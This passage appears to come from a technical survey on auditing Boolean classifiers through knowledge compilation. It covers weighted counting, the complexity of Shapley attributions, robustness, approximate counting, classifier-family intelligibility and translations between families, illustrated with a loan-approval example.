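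Audemard and colleagues also use ratios of counts to measure how common a feature is among the inputs in a class. One of the four profiles that version 1 approves has a previous default, so the frequency of that feature in the approved class is 1/4. Mandatory features have a frequency of 1, and forbidden features have a frequency of 0.

Counts can also reveal odd behaviour in classifiers with several labels. In Audemard and colleagues' example, three decision trees vote on whether a fruit is a grapefruit, a banana or an apple. Of the eight possible fruits, one gets no label and one gets two, grapefruit and banana. Five fruits get at least one of those two labels. No fruit is labelled both a grapefruit and an apple, although a user would probably expect grapefruits to resemble apples more than they resemble bananas.

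Some real profiles are more common than others, so weighted counting gives each profile a weight and adds up the weights of the accepted ones. In the version Pote and Meel use, each feature has its own probability, and a profile's weight is the product of the probabilities of its values, which assumes that the features are independent. On a d-DNNF, the program runs the usual counting pass with these probabilities in place of the 1s.

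Suppose 60% of applicants have a stable income and 50% have savings, independently of each other and of credit history. Version 1 approves applicants without a default unless they lack both a stable income and savings, so their approval rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Applicants with a default need both, so their rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If 20% of all applicants have a default, the overall approval rate is 70%, and about 9% of approved applicants have a default.

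### When features are correlated

The same shares of income and savings can produce very different gaps between the groups:

| Distribution of income and savings | Rate without default | Rate with default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profiles equally common | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 60% income, 50% savings, independent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Same shares, and everyone with savings has an income | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
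| Same shares, with as little overlap as possible | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gap equals the share of applicants who have exactly one of income and savings, because credit history matters only for them. An auditor who knows how common each feature is, but not how often the features occur together, can therefore conclude only that the gap is between 0.1 and 0.9.

Every row also uses the same probabilities of income and savings for people with and without a default. If only 30% of people with a default have an income and 20% have savings, independently within that group, their approval rate falls from 0.3 to 0.06. A distribution in which the features are independent within each group is called naive Bayes. Using this distribution adds little work, because the program still runs one weighted count per group, each with its own probabilities.

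Computing approval rates from a data set of past applicants is even simpler and needs no compilation. The program runs the classifier on every record and averages the decisions in each group. The resulting rates describe those records and may not hold for future applicants.

Other distributions can make the calculation hard. Suppose the only profiles that can occur are those a second circuit accepts, and all of them are equally likely. The approval rate is then the number of profiles that both the classifier and the second circuit accept, divided by the number that the second circuit accepts. If both are OBDDs with the same variable order, the program can combine them and count. If their orders differ, even deciding whether the approval rate is above zero is NP-complete, because it means deciding whether the two diagrams accept a common input. An auditor who wants realistic rates should therefore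 choose the forms of the distribution and the classifier together.

### Shapley attributions

A rejected or approved applicant may ask how much each feature contributed to the decision. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, are a popular way to answer this, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is their best-known use in machine learning. Imagine revealing an applicant's values one at a time in a random order. After each step, we work out the approval rate among all applicants who share the values revealed so far. A feature's attribution is the average change in this rate when its value is revealed, over all possible orders. As a formula,

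φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S and i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S of features that exclude feature i, and v(S) is the approval rate once the values in S are known.

For applicant 111, with all profiles equally common, the rate starts at 1/2:

| Order of revealing | Approval rate after each step | Change due to the default |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3/4, 1, 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 3/4, 1, 1 | 0 |
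| A, C, B | 3/4, 1/2, 1 | −1/4 |
| B, C, A | 3/4, 1/2, 1 | −1/4 |
| C, A, B | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | −1/4 |
| C, B, A | 1/4, 1/2, 1 | −1/4 |

The default gets an attribution of −1/6, while income and savings get 1/3 each. These add up to 1/2, the difference between this applicant's approval probability of 1 and the average approval rate of 1/2. The default has a negative attribution even though the sufficient reason for the decision, "income and savings", leaves it out, because a default lowers the chance of approval when income and savings are not both known.

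With 256 features, the SHAP formula has 2²⁵⁵ terms for each feature. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing all the attributions and computing the expected prediction are equally hard for any classifier, up to polynomial factors. For a yes/no classifier, the expected prediction is the approval rate, which is a weighted count.

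The attributions add up to the decision minus the average approval rate, so anyone who has them can work out the rate. To compute the attributions from approval rates, the program only needs the total of v(S) for each set size, because the formula gives the same weight to all sets of the same size. It can get these totals by changing the feature probabilities so that each feature independently takes the applicant's value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise keeps its usual distribution. The approval rate in this mixture, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, is a polynomial in z whose coefficients are the totals. The program computes the rate for n + 1 different values of z and solves the resulting linear equations.

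For applicant 111's default, the program compares version 1 with C = 1, which is "A and B", to version 1 with C = 0, which is "A or B". Their polynomials are 1/4 + z + z² and 3/4 + 2z + z², and the first minus the second is −1/2 − z. Half of the applicants have a default, so revealing it changes the polynomial by only half of this difference, −1/4 − z/2. The formula weights sets of size 0 by 1/3 and sets of size 1 by 1/6, which gives −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6, as in the table.

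Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, independently found a more direct algorithm for deterministic and decomposable circuits. It also assumes independent features, but allows them to have more than two values. They show that both circuit properties are necessary, because under a mild condition attributions are at least as hard as counting, which is #P-hard if either property is missing. This holds even if all inputs are equally likely.

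Van den Broeck and colleagues' theorem also applies to other models. With independent features, attributions take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, ensembles that average their trees' outputs, and CNFs of bounded treewidth. They are #P-hard for CNFs and DNFs in general, for neural networks with sigmoid activations, and even for a model as simple as logistic regression with all inputs equally likely. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a sigmoid function, and averaging the result over all inputs is as hard as counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

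The 2025 paper *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* examines ensembles of k decision trees. If the features are independent, a program can compute the approval rate by going through every combination of one leaf per tree and adding up the probabilities of those that lead to approval. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, but 100 such trees have 10²⁰⁰. The paper shows that the problem is complete for the class #W[1], so researchers do not expect any algorithm to avoid a running time whose exponent grows with k.

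### Three kinds of attribution

When features are correlated, attributions are much harder to compute than group rates. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that under a naive Bayes distribution, it is NP-hard to decide whether an attribution exceeds a given threshold, even for a function that returns the value of one feature. On a data set, a single pass over the records gives the approval rate, but computing exact attributions is #P-hard. The attributions require a separate average for every subset of the applicant's values, each over a different selection of records.

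These results concern conditional attributions, where v(S) averages over people who share the applicant's values in S. Two common variants fill in the unknown features differently. Interventional attributions copy them from a randomly drawn person, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Baseline attributions copy them from one fixed reference profile. When features are independent, conditional and interventional attributions are identical.

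Interventional and conditional attributions can disagree about discrimination when features are correlated. Suppose a classifier approves everyone from one postcode and no one else, half of all applicants live there, and postcode matches ethnicity exactly. For an approved applicant, the interventional attributions are 1/2 for postcode and 0 for ethnicity, which the classifier never uses. The conditional attributions are 1/4 each, because learning either fact reveals the decision. An auditor looking for proxies might prefer conditional attributions, but a developer could fairly object that they assign influence to a feature the classifier ignores. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to correlations and misleading importance scores among the known weaknesses of Shapley attributions.

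Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compared the three kinds across classifiers and distributions. The distributions include independent features, data sets and hidden Markov models, in which features are correlated through an unobserved state that changes from one feature to the next. In the table below, "hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists under standard assumptions.

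| Classifier | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, averaging tree ensembles, linear regression | polynomial | polynomial for all three distributions | polynomial for independent features, hard for the other two |
| Tree ensembles that vote | hard | hard, even for independent features | hard, even for independent features |
| Neural networks with sigmoid activations | hard | hard, even for independent features | hard, even for independent features |

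Interventional attributions are easier to compute on a data set because they are the average of the baseline attributions over all records. TreeSHAP, a popular program for tree-based models, typically computes this kind. An auditor should not treat its output as evidence about proxies.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extended the positive results for interventional attributions to tensor trains. A tensor train reads the features in a fixed order and multiplies one small matrix per feature, much as an OBDD moves from one layer of nodes to the next. If both the classifier and the distribution are tensor trains, exact attributions can be computed in polynomial time, and even faster on parallel computers. Tensor trains can express distributions with independent features, the empirical distribution of a data set, and hidden Markov models.

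They also studied neural networks whose weights and activations take only two values. Computing attributions for these networks is hard even with a single hidden layer, but takes polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed. The running time grows roughly as Rᵂ, where W is the width and R is the threshold at which neurons switch on. For R = 10, a width of 5 gives a factor of 100,000, and a width of 50 gives 10⁵⁰.

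Other researchers change the problem to make it easier. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) averages only over feature orders that respect a causal graph. When a naive Bayes network serves as both the distribution and the causal graph, these asymmetric attributions can be computed in polynomial time for exactly those families of classifiers whose ordinary attributions can be computed in polynomial time when features are independent. Decision trees are one such family. For neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes provable bounds on the exact SHAP values.

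### Average robustness

The robustness of a decision is the smallest number of feature changes that would reverse it. Shi and colleagues average this number over all possible inputs, treating each as equally likely. In version 1, the decisions for applicants 110 and 001 have a robustness of 2 and the other six have a robustness of 1, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25.

Their algorithm turns this average into a series of counts. The function h₁ accepts the approved inputs. Each later function accepts an input only if the previous function accepts that input and every input that differs from it in one feature. So hₖ accepts exactly the approved inputs with robustness at least k. An approved input with robustness r is accepted by r of these functions, so the functions' counts add up to the total robustness of all approved inputs. For version 1, h₁ accepts four inputs, h₂ accepts only 110 and h₃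 accepts none, for a total of 5. The same procedure on the negated function gives 5 for the rejections.

This method needs more than a language with fast counting. To build each function, the program has to join circuits for all the features with "and", as in the search for stable approvals, and the result can grow exponentially even for SDDs. Even so, Shi and colleagues computed exact averages for small networks that classify handwritten digits.

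They also prove that computing average robustness is at least as hard as counting. Take any CNF f and add a new feature x that must be 1. Every accepted input of "f and x" has a robustness of 1, since changing x leads to rejection. The total robustness of the accepted inputs is therefore the number of inputs that f accepts. Deciding whether the average over approvals reaches a threshold is PP-hard. The class PP contains NP and includes questions such as whether a circuit accepts most inputs. A SAT solver can find the robustness of a single decision directly, and Shi and colleagues expect methods of that kind to scale to larger networks.

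### Approximate counts on DNNFs

An audit rarely needs an exact count. An FPRAS (fully polynomial-time randomised approximation scheme) takes a relative error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns an estimate between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the true count. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the circuit, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

Karp and Luby found the first such method for DNFs. Version 1 has three overlapping terms that accept two profiles each, so adding their counts gives 6. The program picks a random term and a random profile that the term accepts, and keeps the pair only if no earlier term accepts the same profile. It keeps four of the six possible pairs, so it keeps about two thirds of its samples, and 6 × 2/3 = 4 is the correct count. With t terms, it keeps at least one pair in t, so a moderate number of samples is enough even when the DNF accepts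 only a tiny share of all inputs.

A DNNF can have many layers of overlapping or-gates, and for years the best known method for approximate counting took quasi-polynomial time. Arenas, Croquevielle and colleagues (2020), in *When is Approximate Counting for Conjunctive Queries Tractable?*, gave an FPRAS for structured DNNFs. Meel and de Colnet (2024), in *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS*, gave one for all DNNFs. Exact counting remains #P-complete.

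Meel and de Colnet's algorithm works from the inputs to the output. For each gate, it stores an estimated count and many small random samples of the partial profiles that the gate accepts. At an and-gate, it combines samples from the two branches and randomly discards some to keep the sets small. At an or-gate, it drops a sample from the second branch if the first branch accepts it too, then estimates the gate's count from the number that remain. Earlier methods tried to keep the samples independent, which took a lot of computation. Meel and de Colnet allow dependence and prove that it has little effect on the accuracy of the estimates.

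The result is mainly theoretical so far. A preliminary step makes the circuit shallower and can square its size. After that step, the bound on the running time is proportional to n¹⁵ × s¹⁴ / ε⁴, where n is the number of variables and s is the size. For 10 variables and a size of 100, n¹⁵ × s¹⁴ is 10⁴³. The real running time may be far below this bound.

These methods assume that all inputs are equally likely, but an auditor can encode independent features with other probabilities. For example, to encode a feature that is true with probability 5/8, the auditor can replace it with a small formula over three fair coin flips that is true for five of the eight outcomes. Pote and Meel use such formulas to extend approximate counting on structured DNNFs to weighted counts.

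### Rare rejections

An FPRAS for approvals doesn't give an FPRAS for rejections. Suppose a classifier with 256 binary features rejects exactly one input. An estimate of its approvals that is accurate to within 1% can still be off by about 10⁷⁵ inputs, so subtracting it from 2²⁵⁶ doesn't give a useful estimate of the number of rejections.

No cleverer method for DNNFs is likely to avoid this. An estimate of the number of rejections with a relative error below 100% is 0 exactly when the classifier rejects nobody, so a method that produced such estimates could be used to decide validity, which is hard for DNNFs. An auditor who cares about rare rejections needs a DNNF for rejections, which may be exponentially larger than the one for approvals.

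Estimates of gaps between groups have a similar problem. If the true rates are 0.800 and 0.796 and each estimate is within 1% of its true rate, the estimated gap can be anywhere from about −0.012 to 0.020. The ratio of the two rates is safer to estimate because small relative errors stay small when we divide.

Attributions are also differences between rates, and Arenas, Barceló and colleagues prove that they have no FPRAS on DNFs under standard assumptions. Take any DNF f and a new feature x, and consider "f or x" for an applicant with x = 1. Revealing x never lowers the approval rate, and it sometimes raises it unless f is valid. The attribution of x is therefore 0 if f is valid and positive otherwise, so estimating it to within a relative error would decide whether f is valid. Arenas and colleagues extend the result to DNFs without negation whose terms have at most two features, where validity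 is trivial to check. Even deciding which of two features has the higher attribution is hard on DNFs without negation.

### Counting with a SAT solver

For CNFs, approvals are hard to estimate. An estimate within any relative error below 100% would show whether the count is zero, which would solve the satisfiability problem. A program could then fix the features one at a time, keeping the count nonzero at each step, and check the final input, so it would never give a false "yes". An FPRAS for CNF approvals would therefore imply NP = RP. RP is the class of yes/no questions that a fast randomised algorithm can answer with no false "yes" and at most a 50% chance of missing a true one. Most researchers consider NP = RP very unlikely. The rejections of a CNF have an FPRAS because its negation is a DNF.

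In practice, counters for CNFs hand the hard part to a SAT solver. Pavan, Vinodchandran and colleagues (2021), in *Model Counting meets F0 Estimation*, describe the method, which goes back to Stockmeyer:

1. The program draws m random parity conditions, such as "an odd number of features 2, 5 and 9 are 1". Together they divide all inputs into 2ᵐ cells of roughly equal size.
2. The solver lists accepted inputs in one cell and stops if their number passes a threshold.
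3. If the cell holds too many, the program adds another condition and tries again. Otherwise it multiplies the number found by 2ᵐ.
4. It repeats the procedure with fresh conditions and takes the median of the estimates.

For version 1, the condition "A + B is even" leaves 110 and 111, which gives the correct estimate, 2 × 2 = 4. The condition "A + B + C is odd" leaves 010, 100 and 111, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. Larger cells reduce this error. Each accepted input lands in the chosen cell with probability 1/2ᵐ, independently of any other single input. So if a cell holds 10,000 accepted inputs on average, the standard deviation of that number is at most 100, or 1% of the average.

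The method is consistent with the hardness result because the solver may take exponential time. Pavan and colleagues report that such counters nevertheless handle formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, with over 99% of the running time spent in the solver. An auditor can also run the method on the negated classifier to estimate rare rejections, which an FPRAS for DNNF approvals cannot do.

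### Random testing

An auditor who only needs an approval rate to within a fixed margin can estimate it by testing random inputs instead of counting exactly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) independent samples put the estimate within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of 0.01 at 99% confidence requires about 26,500 samples, however many features the classifier has. The auditor doesn't need to know how the classifier works, and can draw the samples from real applicants so that the estimate reflects correlations between features.

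To compare groups, the auditor needs about 26,500 samples from each one, which takes about 2.65 million random records if a group makes up 1% of applicants. Sampling also works for interventional attributions. The program draws a random feature order and a random person, then runs the classifier before and after revealing the feature. About 106,000 such draws estimate one attribution to within 0.01 at 99% confidence, even for a neural network whose attributions are #P-hard to compute exactly.

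Random testing estimates a rate to within an absolute margin, so it is of little use for rare events. With a margin of 0.01, an auditor can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from zero. Estimating a rate of one in a billion to within 10% of its value takes more than a hundred billion random samples, whereas the running time of a fully polynomial randomized approximation scheme (FPRAS) doesn't depend on how rare the accepted inputs are.

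A classifier can pass every random test and still fail on many inputs. If it passes a million such tests, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 in a million. If the inputs are images with 256 black or white pixels, and every image is equally likely, that bound still allows more than 10⁷¹ failing inputs.

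## Where trained classifiers stand before compilation

Some classifiers already have the structure needed to answer audit questions quickly. A decision tree, for example, is a special case of an FBDD, so an auditor can query it without compiling it. Forests, linear formulas and neural networks usually lack this structure, and which questions are hard depends on the type of model.

### Nine queries on seven families

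*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares seven families of yes/no classifiers: decision trees, DNFs, decision lists, random forests, boosted trees, Boolean multilayer perceptrons and binarised neural networks. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first matching rule decides. Trees vote equally in a random forest, but their votes are weighted in boosted trees. A Boolean multilayer perceptron is a neural network whose neurons output 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. In a binarised network, the weights can only be −1 or 1.

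The comparison uses nine queries, shown here with their answers for version 1 of the loan classifier:

| Query | Answer for version 1 |
|---|---|
| Keep as few of an input's 1s as possible without changing the decision | For 111: 010 or 100 |
| Find one sufficient reason | For 111: income and savings |
| List the nearest inputs that get the other decision | For 111: 011 and 101 |
| Count the inputs in a class | 4 approved |
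| List the inputs in a class | 010, 100, 110 and 111 |
| Identify mandatory or forbidden features | None |
| Identify features that never matter | None |
| Identify features that only help | Income and savings |
| Find the greatest distance from an input to any other in its class | For 110: one change |

Decision trees support all nine queries in polynomial time. For queries that return a list, this means polynomial time between consecutive items. The other six families support none of the nine queries unless P = NP.

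Trees even do better than FBDDs, which make it hard to check whether a feature only helps an applicant. Each leaf of a tree has a single path, so a program can compare two trees by taking each pair of leaves, one from each tree, and checking whether the same applicant could reach both. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have a million such pairs. In an FBDD, a huge number of paths can lead to the same leaf.

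Audemard and colleagues require each query to work for both approvals and rejections, which explains the result for DNFs. A program can easily list the inputs that a DNF accepts, but finding even one input that the DNF rejects is NP-hard.

### Turning a formula into a random forest

The hardness proof for forests starts from a CNF with k clauses. It turns each clause into a small tree that tests the clause's literals one by one and votes "yes" as soon as one holds. It then adds k − 1 trees that always vote "no". A majority of the 2k − 1 trees is k, so the forest approves an applicant only if every clause tree votes "yes".

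Version 1's CNF is "(A or B) and (A or not C) and (B or not C)", which gives three clause trees and two trees that always vote "no". Applicant 100 satisfies all three clauses and gets three votes out of five. Applicant 101 fails the last clause and gets only two.

An auditor may want to know whether a protected feature x ever affects a forest's decisions. Given any CNF f that does not mention x, we can turn "f and x" into a forest. If no input satisfies f, the forest rejects everyone, so x never matters. If some input satisfies f, the forest approves it when x = 1 and rejects it when x = 0, so x matters. A fast check for forests would therefore also solve the satisfiability problem. Audemard and colleagues use similar small changes to the formula for the other eight queries.

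The same formulas can be encoded in the other families. Giving every tree the same weight turns the forest into boosted trees. In a neural network, each clause can have its own hidden neuron that fires when the clause is satisfied, and the output neuron can fire only when all the hidden neurons do.

### Which families translate into which

De Colnet and Marquis (2023), in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, ask when a program can rewrite a classifier from one family as an equivalent classifier from another without making it much larger. From least to most compact, the families are decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, and neural networks of the two kinds above. A program can translate any classifier into a later family in polynomial time, but translating it into any earlier family can make it exponentially larger.

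| Function | Small as | Exponentially large as |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Random forest | Decision tree |
| A weighted threshold function | Boosted trees | Random forest |
| Parity | Neural network, DNNF | Boosted trees |
| CNFs built from expander graphs | Random forest | DNNF |

Some forests are easy to compile even though no small decision tree computes the same function. One example is majority, which accepts an input if most of its features are 1. With 21 features, a forest needs only 21 trees with a single test each. In a decision tree, an input with exactly eleven 1s must reach a leaf whose path has tested all eleven of those features, because changing an untested one to 0 would leave a majority of 0s. No two such inputs can share a leaf, so the tree needs at least 352,716 accepting leaves. An OBDD for the same function needs 121 decision nodes, because its nodes only have to record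 how many 1s and 0s have been read so far.

The weighted threshold function of Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov has 4n² + 2n features and adds up products of pairs of features, with weights up to 2ⁿ. Boosted trees can express it with about 4n² trees of three tests each, because a weight of 2ⁿ takes only n + 1 binary digits. A forest has no weights, so the obvious translation copies a tree 2ⁿ times, and de Colnet and Marquis prove that every forest for this function has size at least proportional to 2ⁿᐟ² / n^2.5. For n = 100, about 40,000 small boosted trees are enough, while a forest needs at least roughly ten billion nodes, ignoring a constant factor. The gap depends on weights of unlimited length. If every weight has a fixed number of digits, forests are as succinct as boosted trees, although the translation may still be impractical.

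Parity is hard for boosted trees because each leaf is a term, so the ensemble is a weighted vote over terms. De Colnet and Marquis cite Goldmann's theorem that such a vote needs at least ¼ × (4/3)ⁿᐟ² terms to compute the parity of n features, when n is large enough. For 256 features, this formula gives more than 10¹⁵ terms. A neural network can do it with 256 hidden neurons. The first fires if at least one feature is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output neuron alternately adds and subtracts their signals, which gives 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even.

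DNNFs and forests are incomparable, since neither always translates compactly into the other. Parity has a small OBDD, and therefore a small DNNF, but no small forest. An expander-graph formula has a small forest, in which each clause "x or y" becomes a tree with two tests, but no small DNNF. No compiler can therefore turn every forest into a small DNNF, even if each tree makes at most two tests.

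Fast translations between classifiers let an auditor reuse tools. For example, an auditor with a program that finds nearest counterfactuals for neural networks can translate a lender's boosted trees into a network and run the program on the network. The answers are exact for the original trees because the two classifiers are equivalent. Most of the translations take linear time. Popular programs such as XGBoost put a separate weight on each leaf. De Colnet and Marquis convert these trees into ordinary boosted trees in quadratic time by making one copy of a tree for each distinct leaf weight.

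All nine queries are hard on forests, and therefore also on boosted trees and networks, because forests translate quickly into both. A fast algorithm for either would give a fast algorithm for forests. This strengthens Audemard and colleagues' result for binarised networks, because their proof required each feature to be fed into the network twice.

If no compact translation exists, an auditor has no guarantee that tools for one family will work on the other. For example, a program for boosted trees may be useless for a network that computes parity. But the lack of a translation doesn't show that questions about networks are harder to answer, and all nine queries are hard on both families.

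### Trees, linear classifiers and neural networks

Audemard and colleagues look only at families that can express every Boolean function, which excludes linear classifiers. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare linear classifiers with FBDDs and neural networks. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, add questions about a classifier's behaviour on all inputs. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* covers ensembles of trees. Together with the forest proof above, their results give this table:

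| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these values guarantee the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Would at most k changes flip the decision? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂-complete | Σ₂-complete |
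| How many completions of a partial profile get approval? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Does this feature ever matter? | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Σ₂ is the level of the polynomial hierarchy just above NP. It contains the problems that would be in NP if a program could solve any NP problem in a single step.

Individual decisions of a linear classifier are easy to explain because a program can rank the features by how much each one affects the score. Version 1 approves when A + B − C is at least 1. Applicant 110 scores 2, and changing any one feature lowers the score by 1, so it takes two changes to lose the loan. When the weights differ, the program first changes the feature that lowers the score most. To find a smallest sufficient reason, it fixes the applicant's values in the same order and stops when the applicant would pass even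 if all the other features took their worst values.

Ranking doesn't help with counting, which is #P-complete when the weights can be very large. Barceló and colleagues show that a program can still approximate the count efficiently, and can compute it exactly if the weights are small integers. To get the exact count, the program goes through the features one by one and records how many combinations lead to each running total. With 256 features and integer weights between −100 and 100, there are at most 25,601 totals, so this takes about 6.6 million steps. The running totals can also serve as the nodes of an OBDD, so linear classifiers with small integer weights are easy to compile.

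Large weights also make it hard to tell whether a protected feature ever matters. Suppose the other features have weights 14, 22, 38 and 50, the protected feature has weight 1, and approval takes a score of at least 61. The protected feature matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 60. Here 22 + 38 = 60, so the protected feature decides the outcome for applicants who have just those two of the other features. If 38 becomes 40, no combination adds up to 60 and the protected feature never matters. Deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

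Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a global sufficient reason if its values fix the decision for every applicant. They prove that each function has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of all the features that can affect a decision, but that a single decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons. This makes the smallest global reason easier to find than the smallest reason for one applicant in decision trees and neural networks, but in linear classifiers it is harder to find.

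Bassan and colleagues state their fast global algorithms for FBDDs in general, but the method they describe compares pairs of leaves, which suits trees. Checking whether a feature matters in an FBDD is as hard as testing whether two FBDDs are equivalent, a problem the map lists as open. The table therefore gives their result only for decision trees.

Large tree ensembles are hard to query even if each tree is tiny. Satisfiability remains NP-complete when every clause has three literals, so the conversion above gives hard forests whose trees each make at most three tests. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves that the number of trees matters more than their size. If the number of trees is fixed, going through every combination of leaves, as for approval rates, takes polynomial time and answers all the questions in the top four rows except the smallest sufficient reason. Developers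 who want to answer these questions are therefore better off with a few deep trees than many shallow ones.

Combining just two linear classifiers is enough to make the questions hard. For example, one can approve loan applicants whose weighted total is at least 60, and the other can approve those whose total is at most 60. If both classifiers must approve a loan, only applicants with a total of exactly 60 get one, and finding such an applicant means solving the subset-sum problem.

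### Classifiers with fast or short explanations

A classifier is monotone if each feature only ever helps or only ever hurts. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives a fast way to explain the decisions of any such classifier, even if the auditor can only run it. To check whether income and savings guarantee approval by version 1, the method sets the remaining feature to its worst value, C = 1, and runs the classifier once. The classifier approves 111, so the guarantee holds. With 256 features, finding a sufficient reason takes about 256 runs, even on a neural network. However, the auditor has to know that the classifier is monotone, for example because the developer designed it that way.

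Some questions remain hard for monotone classifiers. The expander-graph formulas are monotone because every clause has the form "x or y", so a program can quickly find a sufficient reason for any of their decisions, even though they have no small DNNF. But counting the satisfying assignments of such formulas is #P-complete. Finding a nearest counterfactual is also hard. For an applicant with none of the features, it means finding the smallest set of features that satisfies every clause, which is the NP-complete vertex cover problem.

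In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) study how long explanations are, not how quickly a program can find them. They call a classifier interpretable if every decision has a sufficient reason with at most k features, where k is small. This holds exactly when the approvals and the rejections can each be written as a DNF whose terms have at most k literals. They prove that each DNF then needs at most kᵏ terms. For k = 3, a set of at most 54 reasons is therefore enough to explain every decision, however many features the classifier has.

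Decision trees of depth k meet this condition, but so do some classifiers that need deeper trees. In version 1, having any two of income, savings and no default guarantees approval, and lacking any two guarantees rejection. Every decision therefore has a reason with two features, although a decision tree for version 1 needs depth 3.

Cooper and colleagues propose a new family called nested k-DNFs. The learner arranges literals in a grid of k rows and k columns. Each term combines literals from the left end of one or more rows, at most k in total. Version 1 fits into a grid with the rows "A, not C" and "B, not C". The first row gives "A and not C", the second gives "B and not C", and the first literals of both rows give "A and B". A nested k-DNF uses at most k² features. For k = 5, that is at most 25 features and about 34 million combinations of their values, so an auditor can answer any question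 by checking them all.

Cooper and colleagues measured accuracy on 11 datasets, using decision trees of the same depth k for comparison. Each method did better on some datasets:

| Dataset, with k = 6 | Decision tree | Nested DNF for one class | Nested DNF for the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 99.0% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 92.3% | 77.6% | 79.4% |
| COMPAS | 67.0% | 66.5% | 67.7% |
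| Diabetes | 77.4% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Monks-1 | 83.3% | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Cooper and colleagues consider the two methods comparable overall, but averaged over all 11 datasets, trees are more accurate than nested DNFs for the first class by about one percentage point at k = 2 and about four at k = 6. The learning algorithm is a simple heuristic, so better training might narrow the gap. The experiments don't include forests, boosted trees or neural networks, so they don't show how much accuracy a developer would lose by choosing a nested DNF over one of those.

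### Does "hard" mean "uninterpretable"?

Audemard and colleagues conclude that decision trees are highly intelligible and that the other six families are poorly intelligible, but their proofs show only that no fast algorithm works on every classifier in those six families unless P = NP. The forests in the proof encode hard logical formulas, and nearly half their trees give the same output for every applicant. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such forests. Audemard and colleagues also note that these families can express every Boolean function, while nearly all classifiers used in practice come from more limited classes, which can be trained with a reasonable amount of data. They recommend studying those classes and measuring how hard the queries are in practice.

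Marques-Silva reports that SAT solvers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables, and that exact explanations for random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) notes that finding one sufficient reason for any classifier that runs in polynomial time takes only a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver. The procedure that drops values one by one needs one call per feature. For a neural network, Bassan and colleagues expect that finding a smallest sufficient reason takes exponentially many calls in the worst case.

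Fast queries don't guarantee that people can understand a classifier. Parity has a small OBDD, but every sufficient reason for its decisions includes every feature.

Even a decision tree can mislead people who treat the path to a leaf as the explanation. If version 1's tree tests income, savings and default in that order, applicant 100's path includes the lack of savings, even though income and no default are enough for approval. Marques-Silva notes that explanations read off such models can be arbitrarily redundant. A program can quickly remove the unnecessary features from a tree's explanations.

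The ranking of classifier families also depends on which questions are asked. Decision trees support all nine of Audemard and colleagues' queries, but finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for trees and easy for linear classifiers. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the definitive measure of interpretability, since most definitions of interpretability depend on human judgement. A linear classifier is a good choice if an audit mainly has to explain individual decisions, but a decision tree or a linear classifier with small integer weights is safer if the audit has to prove that a protected feature never affects a decision.

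## Compiling a trained classifier and checking the result

If a lender already uses a neural network or a forest, an auditor who wants fast queries has to compile it. Shi and colleagues did this for networks with yes/no inputs and step activations, in which each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Such a neuron computes a Boolean function of its inputs, even though its weights can be any real numbers. In one of their examples, a neuron outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. This happens when ABC is 010, 100, 110 or 111, so the neuron computes the same function as version 1 of the loan classifier, with different weights.

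The program compiles each neuron into an OBDD, connects these diagrams the way the neurons are connected, and turns the resulting circuit into an SDD.

### Compiling one neuron

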